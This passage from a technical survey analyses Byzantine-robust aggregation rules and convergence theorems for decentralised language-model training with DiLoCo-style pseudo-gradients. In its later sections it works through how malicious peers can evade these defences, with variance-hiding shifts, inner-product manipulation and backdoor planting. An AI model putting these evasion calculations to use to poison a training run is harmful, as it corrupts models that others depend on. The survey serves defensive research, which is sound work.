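$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}\Delta_j .$$

In the 17-peer example, each peer at +1 has nine updates at +1 and seven at −1 among its 16 nearest, so its value becomes 0.125. Each peer at −1 has eight of each, so its value becomes 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.125, so one malicious peer now shifts the result by 0.125 instead of 1. In the earlier five-peer example, mixing turns all four honest updates into the honest average, and every rule in the table except the plain average then returns that value exactly.

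Mixing costs about $dn^2$ operations, as Krum does. If the following rule has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

This shrinks in proportion to $f$, but the factor of 8 matters in a small group. With one malicious peer among 17, adding the step lowers the bound for the median from 4.6 to 2.8. With four, adding it raises the bound from 8.3 to 23, so the theory gives no reason to do so.

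Allouah and colleagues nevertheless found a large benefit with those same numbers, 17 peers of which four were malicious. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits and gave the honest peers very different mixes of digits. Under the worst of five attacks, mixing raised accuracy from 10% (guessing) to 70% for Krum, from 19% to 75% for the coordinate-wise median, from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean and from 58% to 75% for the geometric median. Averaging without an attack reached 98%. The peers exchanged momentum after every step, so these results apply to DiLoCo only by analogy.

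### What changes with pseudo-gradients

The bounds hold for any set of vectors, so they apply directly to the pseudo-gradients of a language model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani et al., 2024) applies the same definition to updates that peers accumulate over several local steps.

Pseudo-gradients are much larger than single steps, but their size alone does no harm. If every update becomes 100 times longer, each rule's output also becomes 100 times longer, and both sides of the inequality grow by a factor of 10,000, so it still holds. But rules with a fixed threshold, such as some forms of clipping, need retuning.

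The ratio of honest spread to useful signal matters. In the noise model from the previous section, a cosine of 0.1 between honest peers' pseudo-gradients means a shared signal of length 1 and independent noise of length 3. With 16 honest peers, the mean squared distance from their average is then about 8.4. The aggregate is certain to make progress along the signal only if its error is shorter than the signal, which requires $\kappa$ below $1/8.4\approx0.12$.

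With two malicious peers among 17, no rule can meet this condition, because the minimum $\kappa$ is 0.15. With one, the minimum is 0.07, but the best proven value in the table is 0.43, for the trimmed mean. That value allows an error almost twice as long as the signal. At a cosine of 0.3, the trimmed mean would just meet the condition. These are worst cases over all possible sets of updates, and actual training may go much better, but at the lower cosines reported for DiLoCo, the definition does not rule out a round that moves the model backwards.

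Krum wastes most of the peers' work when honest updates are nearly perpendicular, because it returns only one update. At a cosine of 0.1 between peers, its output has a cosine of 0.32 with the signal, compared with 0.81 for the average of 17 updates. Multi-Krum with $m=13$ reaches 0.77 if all the updates it selects are honest.

Krum's choice is also close to arbitrary. Under the noise model, any two honest updates have a squared distance of about 18, so Krum mainly selects the update with the least noise. A malicious peer can exploit this by computing the honest average, where most of the noise has cancelled, and sending it with the sign reversed. The reversed average has a squared distance of only about 15 from each honest update, so Krum selects it.

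If four of 17 peers do this, Multi-Krum with $m=13$ keeps all four and discards four honest peers instead. The remaining signal is $(9-4)/13$, or 38% of its strength when all peers are honest. Plain averaging keeps $(13-4)/17$, or 53%, so against this attack Multi-Krum is worse than no defence. The calculation assumes independent noise of equal length, and none of the sources here tested it on DiLoCo updates.

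Distance-based rules add up the differences over all parameters, so a malicious peer can also evade them by making a large change to a few parameters while keeping its total distance ordinary. Damaskinos and colleagues address this with Bulyan, which first selects updates with Multi-Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. Bulyan needs $n\ge 4f+3$, so it tolerates at most three malicious peers among 17.

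A median loses less of the noise reduction from averaging than Krum does, because it is computed separately for each parameter. If the noise is normally distributed, the median of values from 8, 17 or 20 peers is about as noisy as the average of 6, 11 or 14 values, respectively. A trimmed mean that drops the four highest and four lowest of 17 values is about as noisy as an average of 14.

How well the median performs compared with the average depends on the noise in each update. Damaskinos and colleagues trained an image classifier with 19 peers and no attackers. With 250 images per peer in each step, the median needed no more steps than the average, but with 20 images it never reached the average's accuracy. The low cosine similarity between DiLoCo updates suggests that they are closer to the noisier 20-image case, although their experiment used single-step gradients rather than DiLoCo's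 multi-step updates.

Adding peers reduces noise but not bias. If a parameter's updates are skewed, so that a few peers report large values and most report small ones, the median differs from the mean no matter how many peers take part. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that, for this reason, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum can all miss the optimum on simple problems that ordinary training solves, even when no peer is malicious. The paper names language tasks as a typical source of such heavy-tailed data.

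In a language model, this could happen with a rare word. If only six of 17 peers encounter the word during a round, the other 11 barely change the parameters specific to it, and the median discards what the six learned. Longer rounds should help, because each peer processes more text and more peers encounter the word. Summing many inner steps should also make the noise more symmetric. Both effects are inferences, but they favour infrequent exchange. The problem is much worse for sparse messages, where most peers send nothing for most parameters.

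The time needed to compute these rules is unlikely to prevent their use. In the experiments of Damaskinos and colleagues, Multi-Krum took 19% longer than averaging to reach half of the final accuracy, and Bulyan took 43% longer. Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum and 35% with the median. They aggregated after every step of a network with 1.75 million parameters, and they note that aggregation takes a smaller share of the running time when gradients take longer to compute. DiLoCo aggregates only once per round, which spreads the aggregation time over all the inner steps. Data volume is the harder constraint, because 17 dense updates to a 72-billion-parameter model come to about 2.4 terabytes at 16 bits per value.

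### Other replacements for the average, tested without attackers

DiLoCo can train well without a plain average. Horoi and colleagues replaced the average with methods for merging separately fine-tuned models. They noticed that a pseudo-gradient has the same form as the "task vector" from model merging, which is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting point. They used a 178-million-parameter language model, eight peers, $H=30$ and an outer optimizer without momentum, and tuned the learning rates separately for each method.

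| Aggregation rule | What it does | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages every parameter | 2.990 |
| TIES | Drops small entries, lets a weighted majority choose each parameter's sign, averages the values with that sign | 2.997 |
| DARE | Drops random entries and enlarges the rest to compensate | 2.993 |
| TSV-M | Compresses each peer's update matrices to their strongest directions and makes the peers' directions less alike | 3.160 |
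| Iso-C | Sets all singular values of the combined update to their mean | 2.929 |
| Iso-CTS | Iso-C plus directions specific to individual peers | 2.986 |

TIES and DARE did best at the lowest sparsity tested, 0.1, where they differ least from averaging, and their losses rose as they dropped more entries. TSV-M did worse and is computationally heavy. With eight peers, it needs ten singular value decompositions (which break a matrix into its perpendicular directions) for every weight matrix in every round, while Iso-C needs one.

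IsoLoCo, which adds Nesterov momentum to Iso-C, reached 2.889, compared with 2.950 for standard DiLoCo and 2.881 for data-parallel AdamW. Its advantage over DiLoCo grew from 0.061 with eight peers to 0.195 with 128. The advantage was 0.147 at 512 million parameters with 64 peers, and 0.029 at one billion parameters with eight peers. Longer rounds reduced the advantage, to 0.017 at $H=240$.

The extra computation is modest. A faster approximation of the decomposition cut total run time by roughly 15% and raised the loss only to 2.902. Tuning is a larger burden, since the best outer learning rate for IsoLoCo rose from 1.8 with eight peers to 9.8 with 128.

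Horoi and colleagues did not test any of these rules against malicious peers, and two of the rules have clear weaknesses. In TIES, a peer that sends a large enough value can decide the sign, and the rule then excludes every honest peer whose value has the opposite sign. IsoLoCo starts from a plain average, so one peer can still choose the directions of the update.

### Could flattening enlarge a small malicious direction?

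The argument in this part is an inference from the algorithm, except where it names a result. Iso-C and IsoLoCo replace the averaged update of a weight matrix as follows:

$$\bar\Delta=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \bar\sigma\sum_k u_kv_k^{\top}.$$

Each term is one direction with strength $\sigma_k$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the mean strength. Flattening sets every strength to $\bar\sigma$, so a direction weaker than the mean grows by a factor of $\bar\sigma/\sigma_k$. Suppose honest training produces two directions with strengths 3 and 0.9, and a malicious peer adds a third with strength 0.03. After flattening, all three have strength 1.31, and the malicious direction has grown about 44-fold.

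This effect would usually be weaker in real updates, because noise from honest peers gives the averaged matrix some strength in every direction. A malicious contribution weaker than that noise would mix with it instead of forming a separate direction, and flattening would enlarge both together. A malicious peer could avoid the noise by choosing directions that honest peers' updates rarely use, if the matrix has any.

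Flattening also reduces any direction stronger than the mean, which limits how far an attacker who sends a large update can dominate the others. It doesn't limit the total size of the update, because a very large malicious direction raises the mean.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) reports the closest attack experiments. Its method combines the peers' momentum with a robust rule, then flattens the singular values of the result. Its theory measures aggregation error by the sum of the error's singular values, which for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be up to 64 times the error's Euclidean length. The ratio is largest when the error is spread evenly over many weak directions, so a rule that looks accurate by Euclidean distance may be much less accurate after the singular values are flattened.

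Malinovsky and colleagues tested the combination in simulated attacks on image classifiers and a 38-million-parameter language model. It gave better accuracy or perplexity than the versions based on ordinary or normalised gradient steps. However, the peers exchanged momentum rather than DiLoCo pseudo-gradients, and good accuracy under attack is only weak evidence that an attacker has not planted a direction.

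A cautious operator may not need to boost weak directions. Horoi and colleagues lowered only the strong singular values to the mean, left the weak ones alone, and got a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for full flattening and 2.950 for DiLoCo. This keeps over 90% of full flattening's improvement over DiLoCo and would avoid most of the amplification.

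## What the convergence theorems say about local steps

The coefficient $\kappa$ limits how far malicious peers can move the aggregate in a single round. Convergence theorems address whether those errors fade or build up over a whole run. For neural networks, these theorems usually bound the average squared length of the gradient of the honest peers' loss, which approaches zero as training levels off.

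The theorems below assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in the inner steps, and all the experiments train image classifiers. Applying the theorems or the experimental results to language models trained with DiLoCo is extrapolation.

Three constants recur in the theorems. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ measures how far the gradient of one batch is from the peer's true gradient. The heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ measures how far the honest peers' true gradients are from their average because the peers hold different data. The smoothness constant $L$ is the largest rate at which the gradient can change as the parameters change.

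### A bound that grows with the round

Data and Diggavi (2020) believed their paper, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, was the first to analyze local steps combined with protection against malicious peers. They assume that $\sigma^2$ and $\zeta^2$ are finite and that fewer than a quarter of the peers in each round are malicious. The server divides each peer's total movement by the learning rate to recover the sum of its $H$ gradients. A filter from robust statistics then estimates the mean of the honest peers' sums, provided at least three quarters of the vectors cluster together.

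With an inner learning rate of $1/(8HL)$, the squared gradient falls until it reaches an error floor of order

$$H\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n}\right)\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'}+H\zeta^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of peers in a round, $\delta$ is the fraction of peers that are malicious, and $\delta'$ is a safety margin, with $\delta+\delta'\le 1/4$. Both parts grow in proportion to $H$, which suggests that less frequent exchange helps the attacker.

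The bound is too loose to support that conclusion, partly because Data and Diggavi allow the noise in a sum of $H$ gradients to have variance $H^2\sigma^2$, as if every step's noise could point in the same direction. Independent noise would give $H\sigma^2$. Part of the floor also remains when no peer is malicious, although ordinary federated averaging has no such floor.

The guarantee is also vacuous at DiLoCo's scale. With 17 peers and 72 billion parameters, $d/n$ is about 4 billion. The guarantee can fail with probability up to $\exp(-\delta'^2(1-\delta)n/16)$ per round, which is above 0.93 for $n = 17$, so the theorem guarantees nothing after two rounds. Data and Diggavi had in mind servers that sample thousands of devices. Their version for full-batch gradients removes the dependence on $d$ and the chance of failure, but its floor still grows with $H$.

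### FedRo: a bound that shrinks

In 2024, Allouah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about noise. Their algorithm, FedRo, resembles a DiLoCo round that uses SGD instead of AdamW, a robust rule instead of the average, and no outer momentum. It can also pick a random subset of peers each round. Their analysis assumes that every honest peer's loss is smooth, whereas Data and Diggavi assumed this only for the average loss.

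The theorem requires the inner learning rate $\eta$ and outer learning rate $\alpha$ to satisfy

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{16LH}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\alpha\le\frac{1}{36LH}.$$

When all $n$ peers take part in each of $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient is then at most

$$\frac{5\,\Delta_0}{TH\eta\alpha}+\frac{20L\eta\alpha\,\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{10}{3}\eta^2L^2(H-1)\sigma^2+\frac{40}{3}\eta^2L^2H(H-1)\zeta^2+165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{H}+6\zeta^2\right).$$

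- The term with $\Delta_0$, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, shrinks as training continues.
- The term divided by $n$ is ordinary gradient noise, which averaging over more peers reduces.
- The two terms with $\eta^2L^2$ are the cost of client drift. They vanish at $H=1$ and arise because later gradients in a round come from a peer's own parameters instead of the shared ones.
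- The term with $\kappa$ is the error that malicious peers can cause. It contains neither $T$ nor a learning rate, so neither longer training nor smaller steps reduce it.

The $\sigma^2/H$ in the malicious term comes from the honest spread. With SGD, a pseudo-gradient is $\eta$ times a sum of $H$ gradients, whose noise partly cancels, as in the earlier scaling argument. Allouah and colleagues prove that the mean squared distance of honest updates from their average is at most

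$$3H\eta^2\sigma^2+18H^2\eta^2\zeta^2 .$$

A robust rule's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times this amount. Dividing by $H^2\eta^2$ puts the error on the scale of one gradient and gives the bound $\kappa(3\sigma^2/H+18\zeta^2)$. The rest of the proof multiplies this bound by 55.

The drift terms are small under these conditions because the theorem excludes the learning rates at which they would become large. At the largest inner learning rate the theorem allows, they add at most about $0.013\,\sigma^2/H+0.052\,\zeta^2$. With one malicious peer among 17 and the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ of 0.43, the malicious term is about $70\,\sigma^2/H+422\,\zeta^2$.

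The theorem also gives no reason to prefer local steps to a larger batch. A peer could take one step of length $H\eta$ on a batch $H$ times larger, which would also reduce the noise variance to $\sigma^2/H$. The bound is then the same but without the drift terms, so the protection comes from processing more data before each exchange.

### Rounds of 1, 30 and 500 steps

The table uses $\sigma^2=100$ and $\zeta^2=1$ in arbitrary units. The last two columns use DiLoCo's outer learning rate of 0.7, for which the limit on $\eta\alpha$ is the stricter condition.

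| $H$ | $\sigma^2/H+6\zeta^2$ | Same, if all peers have the same data distribution | Largest permitted $\eta$ | Largest $L$ that permits $\eta=0.0004$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 100 | $1/(25L)$ | 99 |
| 30 | 9.3 | 3.3 | $1/(756L)$ | 3.3 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 0.2 | $1/(12{,}600L)$ | 0.20 |

Increasing the number of local steps $H$ from 1 to 30 reduces the influence an attacker can have by over 90%. Increasing it further to 500 reduces the remaining influence by only a third, because differences between the peers' data then dominate. If all peers draw from the same distribution, the benefit continues to grow in proportion to $H$.

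In this theory, longer rounds slow training. The learning-rate condition limits a round's total movement, $H\eta\alpha$, to $1/(36L)$, no matter how many steps the round contains. If two runs take the same number of inner steps at the largest permitted learning rates, the term for the starting loss is therefore 500 times larger with $H=500$ than with $H=1$.

DiLoCo's learning rates almost certainly violate the condition. On a simple quadratic loss, plain gradient descent stays stable up to $\eta=2/L$, about 25,000 times the rate the condition allows at $H=500$. Practitioners generally tune learning rates for speed. A direction with $\eta L=0.1$ would be harmless in ordinary training, but it violates the condition even at $H=1$.

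AdamW makes the mismatch worse. It divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's typical size, then multiplies the result by the learning rate, which peaks at 0.0004 in DiLoCo. If the typical size is 0.001 for some parameter, the step corresponds to a plain SGD rate of 0.4, and the condition at $H=500$ would require $L$ below 0.0002.

The bound's constants are also too large for it to guarantee progress. In the earlier noise model, two honest updates with cosine $c$ have a squared noise-to-signal ratio of $(1-c)/c$. With $\kappa=0.43$ and no differences in data between peers, the malicious term is smaller than the current squared gradient only if $c$ exceeds 0.986. In DiLoCo runs, the measured cosine between peers' updates was typically 0.3 or less. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the error scales with $H$, $\kappa$ and $\zeta^2$, but not for estimating its size.

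### The parts of the error that remain

When peers have different data, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below a certain limit. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives a lower bound of one quarter of the malicious share times the heterogeneity. This limit exists, and $\kappa$ stays above zero, because an honest peer with unusual data can look exactly like a malicious one.

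The error from noise is easier to reduce. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* shows that if each peer sends a slowly changing momentum instead of a fresh gradient, this error falls toward zero at the rate $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}/\sqrt{T}$. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) also prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that local momentum reduces this error, and they derive matching lower bounds.

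FedRo omits momentum because a phone in a large federated network may take part only a few times. This objection to momentum is weaker for DiLoCo, whose peers usually return every round. But AdamW's momentum spans far fewer steps than a typical round contains. DeMo's momentum buffer lasts much longer, which is closer to what these theorems require.

### Experiments with more local steps

Allouah and colleagues tested FedRo with 5 to 35 local steps on two image datasets, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On FEMNIST, 30 of the 150 peers were malicious. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives 15 in the text and 30 in a table. They sampled 26 or 29 peers per round and combined nearest-neighbour mixing with a trimmed mean. Accuracy under the strongest of four attacks rose with the number of local steps.

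These runs set the inner learning rate to $1/H$, so they test the theorem's regime rather than DiLoCo's, which does not shrink the rate in proportion to $H$. They also fixed the number of rounds at 500 or 1,500, so peers taking 35 steps per round processed seven times as much data as peers taking five. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the exchange schedule alone.

A small test in *FUSE* (2026) compared one, two and five local steps at a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and found a drawback to taking more steps. The test trained a digit classifier with one random seed. FUSE is a defence that compares updates with reference directions computed from trusted data.

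| Local steps | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under seven attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.95% | 92.35% | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 94.98% | 91.33% | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 96.06% | 91.45% | 4.6 points |

The two results are compatible. Peers in the *FUSE* test used all their data at every step, so longer rounds had no batch noise to average away, and only the effects of drift remained. DiLoCo has both very noisy batches and a learning rate that allows drift, and neither experiment shows which effect would be larger there.

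FedRo's experiments also showed that sampling peers at random can be risky. With 30 of 150 peers malicious, training failed when a round included fewer than 30 peers, because malicious peers sometimes made up too large a share of the sample. The same can happen at DiLoCo's scale. If each round drew 17 peers at random from a large pool that was 10% malicious, attackers would have a 0.6% chance of holding a majority in at least one of 500 rounds. If the pool was 20% malicious, the chance would be 73%. Covenant-72B did not choose contributors at random, so these figures do not describe that run.

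### Guessing the number of malicious peers wrongly

Rules such as the trimmed mean require an estimate, $\hat f$, of the number of malicious peers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when $\hat f$ differs from the true number $f$.

If the guessed number of malicious peers is too low, training can diverge. For example, if four malicious peers all send huge positive numbers and a trimmed mean drops only three values from each end, one of those numbers stays in the mean, and the attackers can make it as large as they like.

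If the guess is too high, the rule discards honest information. Chen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is then at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

With 17 peers and one attacker, this minimum is 0.07 for a correct guess, 0.33 for a guess of four attackers and 0.78 for a guess of seven. The proof uses $\hat f$ peers whose data favour one solution while all the other peers' data favour another. A rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ attackers has to ignore the smaller group, even when those peers are honest. The resulting error floor is this minimum times the heterogeneity, for any number of local steps.

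Their experiments used 16 peers, a trimmed mean and a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10. Malicious peers sent random noise. Peers took 49 local steps per round when their data differed strongly and 98 when their data was nearly the same, both within the range that DiLoCo runs use.

| Guess $\hat f$ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
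|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of Byzantine peers by one was disastrous whether or not the peers had similar data. Overestimating it did little harm when their data was similar but a great deal when it wasn't. An operator whose peers all sample from one common dataset can therefore err on the high side.

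When workers had very different data and the trimming assumed four attackers, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. The attackers' noise probably supplied many of the extreme values, so trimming removed fewer honest ones. A more careful attacker would avoid extreme values, which would remove this benefit.

### DRAG: correcting updates with trusted data

A server with reliable data of its own does not have to rely on an honest majority. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, introduced DRAG, which pulls each peer's update towards a common direction to reduce client drift. In the version for malicious peers, BR-DRAG, the server obtains this direction $r$ by taking the same number of local steps on a small trusted dataset. It rescales every update $g$ to the length of $r$ and mixes the two:

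$$v=(1-\lambda)\frac{\|r\|}{\|g\|}\,g+\lambda r,\qquad \lambda=c\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,r)\bigr).$$

With $c=0.5$, the value in their experiments, an update that agrees with $r$ keeps its direction. A perpendicular update becomes an equal mixture of itself and $r$, and an update that points the opposite way becomes $r$ exactly.

The convergence theorem allows any share of malicious peers, but it also assumes that honest updates have lengths within a fixed ratio of the reference's and, on a weighted average, point partly in its direction. One version also sets $c$ from the malicious updates' average cosine with $r$, which a server cannot calculate without knowing which peers are malicious.

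The tests used 40 peers, with ten active per round and each taking five local steps. With 30% of peers malicious and reversing their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust, an earlier defence based on trusted data, by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at two levels of heterogeneity. It still converged when 60% of peers were malicious. The server's extra work took 139% as long as one peer's local training on CIFAR-10 and 153% as long on CIFAR-100.

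With DiLoCo's low cosines, this correction would make the aggregate noisier. If an honest update has a cosine of 0.1 with the reference, then $\lambda=0.45$, so almost half of the aggregate comes from the server's own training. Averaging does not reduce the noise in that part, because every peer's corrected update contains the same $r$. In the earlier noise model with 17 honest peers, the aggregate's cosine with the true signal would fall from 0.81 to 0.58. If the honest updates' cosine with the reference turns negative, as the cosine between peers did late in the Streaming DiLoCo runs, the assumption about their direction may also fail.

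### From plain SGD to DiLoCo

The proofs depend on the inner step being proportional to a gradient. *SNOO* (2025) writes DiLoCo in a more general form, in which an arbitrary update $\mathcal T$ takes the gradient's place:

$$\theta_{h+1}=\theta_h-\eta_h\,\mathcal T_h(\theta_h;x_h).$$

For SGD, $\mathcal T$ is an unbiased estimate of the peer's gradient. For AdamW, $\mathcal T$ also depends on the peer's stored optimizer state, and its expected value is generally not proportional to the gradient. The pseudo-gradient is therefore not a multiple of a sum of gradients, so FedRo's bound on the spread among honest peers does not apply.

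Persistent optimizer state could also create its own error floor. In FedRo's theorem, $\zeta=0$ when peers have the same data distribution, so the malicious term vanishes as rounds get longer. With AdamW, differences between peers' private optimizer states would act like heterogeneity, which longer rounds do not remove. None of the theorems bounds these differences.

The limit set by differences in workers' data probably carries over to local steps, because the server can't distinguish an honest minority with unusual data from a malicious one, whatever optimizer produced the messages. The limit would then depend on the spread of the pseudo-gradients instead of the spread of the gradients. Underestimating $f$ also remains dangerous. If more than $f$ workers are malicious, trimming $f$ values from each end can leave an arbitrarily large malicious value in the average, however the messages were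 computed.

The evidence that longer rounds help is weaker. Similarity rose with $H$ in the original DiLoCo runs, which is consistent with a benefit but doesn't establish that the attacker's room shrinks as $1/H$. The earlier calculation suggests that the gain in steep directions stops after a few dozen steps.

There is no convergence proof for this setting. FedRo's outer step applies each robust aggregate only once, while DiLoCo's Nesterov momentum reuses it in later rounds. With $\beta=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.7$, one pseudo-gradient eventually moves the model by seven times its own length, so an error that passes the aggregation rule has a much larger total effect than FedRo's analysis accounts for.

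## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

A robust aggregation rule keeps its output within a certain distance of the honest average, and that distance grows with the honest spread. Variance-hiding attacks use up this allowance on purpose. The malicious peers send ordinary-looking updates that are all displaced in the same direction, and they do so every round, so that shifts too small to stand out add up. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes two of the best-known attacks in one form, which fits the others too:

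$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=\bar\Delta+\gamma\,p .$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the honest updates, $p$ is a direction and $\gamma$ is the size of the shift. The attacks differ in their choice of $p$ and $\gamma$. The original experiments on these attacks all used small classifiers, mostly of images. The DiLoCo figures below are calculated from the noise model, not measured.

### A Little Is Enough

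Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, move every coordinate $k$ by the same number of standard deviations:

$$[\Delta_{\text{mal}}]_k=\mu_k+z\,\sigma_k ,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The shift can equally be negative.

The attackers choose $z$ so that their own value becomes the median. With $n$ peers, $f$ of them malicious, they need $s=\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor-f$ honest peers whose values happen to lie even farther out. Together with those peers they form a majority on one side. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative function $\Phi$, the largest shift that still attracts enough honest company is

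$$z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-f-s}{n-f}\right).$$

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives this form and credits it to Baruch and colleagues, but their February 2019 preprint has $(n-s)/n$ inside the brackets, which yields larger shifts. The form above fits the reasoning better, because only the $n-f$ honest values follow the normal distribution.

The preprint's training loop resembles a DiLoCo round, since each worker trains locally and returns its final parameters. In one test, a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter of a small CIFAR-10 image classifier by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. Averaging diluted the shift to a fifth of its size, whereas Krum could select a malicious update and apply it in full.

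That test used a larger shift than the formula allows. With about 10 malicious workers among 51, the formula's limit is 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.49 in the preprint's version. Later papers often set $z=1$, so a result reported under this attack's name may involve a much larger shift than the formula allows.

Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors. With 24% of workers malicious and shifts limited to 0.2 standard deviations, a pattern in the corner of an image triggered the attacker's label 95% of the time under Krum and 81% under the trimmed mean, but 7% under averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to 52.5% under Krum and 55.6% under the trimmed mean, a loss that an operator training a new model might not notice. With stronger settings on handwritten digits, however, the backdoor worked every time against averaging.

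### The permitted shift with 20 peers

Twenty peers is realistic, because Sarfi and colleagues report that the live 72-billion-parameter SparseLoCo run accepted at most 20 at a time. With four malicious peers, $s=11-4=7$ of the 16 honest peers must lie beyond the shift, so $z=\Phi^{-1}(9/16)=0.16$. With eight malicious peers, only $s=11-8=3$ of the 12 honest peers must lie beyond it, so $z=\Phi^{-1}(9/12)=0.67$.

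If the honest noise has total length $\sigma$, moving every coordinate by $z\sigma_k$ produces a shift of length $z\sigma$. The last two columns compare this shift with the honest signal when the noise is 3 and 10 times as long as the signal, which corresponds to cosines of 0.1 and 0.01 between honest peers.

| Malicious peers | Honest peers needed beyond the shift | Shift per coordinate | Shift ÷ signal, noise 3× | Shift ÷ signal, noise 10× |
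|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 20 | 7 of 16 | $0.16\,\sigma_k$ | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 8 of 20 | 3 of 12 | $0.67\,\sigma_k$ | 2.0 | 6.7 |

The hidden shift is as long as the signal when the noise ratio reaches $1/z$. This happens at a cosine of 0.31 with eight malicious peers and 0.024 with four. Khaled and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.10 with 16 peers. At that value, eight attackers could produce a shift longer than the signal the honest peers share, and four could produce one about half as long as the signal.

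The length of the shift overstates the damage if the attackers want to cancel progress, because they must then estimate the sign of the signal in each parameter from the same noisy updates. If the signal is spread evenly over the parameters, the average of 16 honest updates has the right sign for 91% of parameters at a noise ratio of 3 but only 66% at a ratio of 10. Four attackers who push against those signs cancel 39% of the signal in the first case and 49% in the second. More noise allows a longer shift, but the attackers get more of the signs wrong. Eight attackers cancel 152% and 183%, so the model moves backwards.

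An attacker with a fixed target, such as a backdoor, does not need to estimate the signal, so the full length of its deviation contributes to the attack.

Baruch and colleagues argue that attackers don't need to see honest updates, since they can estimate $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ from the peers they control. With four peers, the estimate of $\mu_k$ is off by about $0.5\,\sigma_k$ per coordinate, three times the intended shift. If participants can read each other's uploads, attackers would do better to wait and read the honest ones.

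The textbook version of the attack also leaves two signs that coordinate-by-coordinate rules cannot detect. Honest updates lie about $\sigma$ from their average, while the malicious ones lie only $0.16\,\sigma$ from it and are identical to each other. A filter that checked for duplicates, or for updates unusually close to the average, would find them. The attacker could disguise both signs by adding random noise, but this would scatter the malicious values away from the median.

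### Inner-product manipulation

Keeping the aggregate near the honest average does not ensure that it points the right way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, build their attack on this gap. The loss is expected to fall only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, and each malicious peer tries to make that product negative by sending

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}}=-\varepsilon\,\bar\Delta .$$

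Attacks with a large $\varepsilon$ work against the median. In the paper's example, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Adding two malicious values, −4 and −2, makes the median −0.1, the lowest honest value. The malicious values are extreme, but the output is still an honest value, with the opposite sign to the honest mean.

An attack on Krum needs a small $\varepsilon$. For example, if six honest peers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three malicious peers all send −0.1, Krum returns −0.1 because the three copies are close to each other and to the lowest honest values. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled up to be very large, which Krum easily rejects.

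For the median, Xie and colleagues prove that the attack can succeed when there are $h$ honest peers and $h-1$ malicious ones, and the signal in every coordinate is smaller than $\sigma_k/\sqrt{h-1}$. With nine honest peers, eight malicious ones and an evenly spread signal, this holds at any cosine below 0.11. The proof covers every noise distribution, but if the noise is normal, the lowest of nine honest values averages 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so attackers who know the signal's direction could reverse the median at cosines up to about 0.69.

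Their theorem for Krum doesn't apply here because it assumes that each honest update's distance from the honest average is at most the norm of that average. At a cosine of 0.1 with 16 honest peers, the distance is about 2.9 and the norm is about 1.25. The attack still works in this case because Krum selects a reversed average under the noise model, as the comparison of distance-based rules showed.

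The experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. With 12 malicious workers, the median failed at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=10$, and it stopped making progress even when the malicious workers sent zeros. With 11, Krum failed at $\varepsilon=0.1$, $0.5$ and $1$ but withstood the attack at $\varepsilon=10$. Nearly half the workers were malicious in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about a run with one or two attackers.

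### Min-max and min-sum

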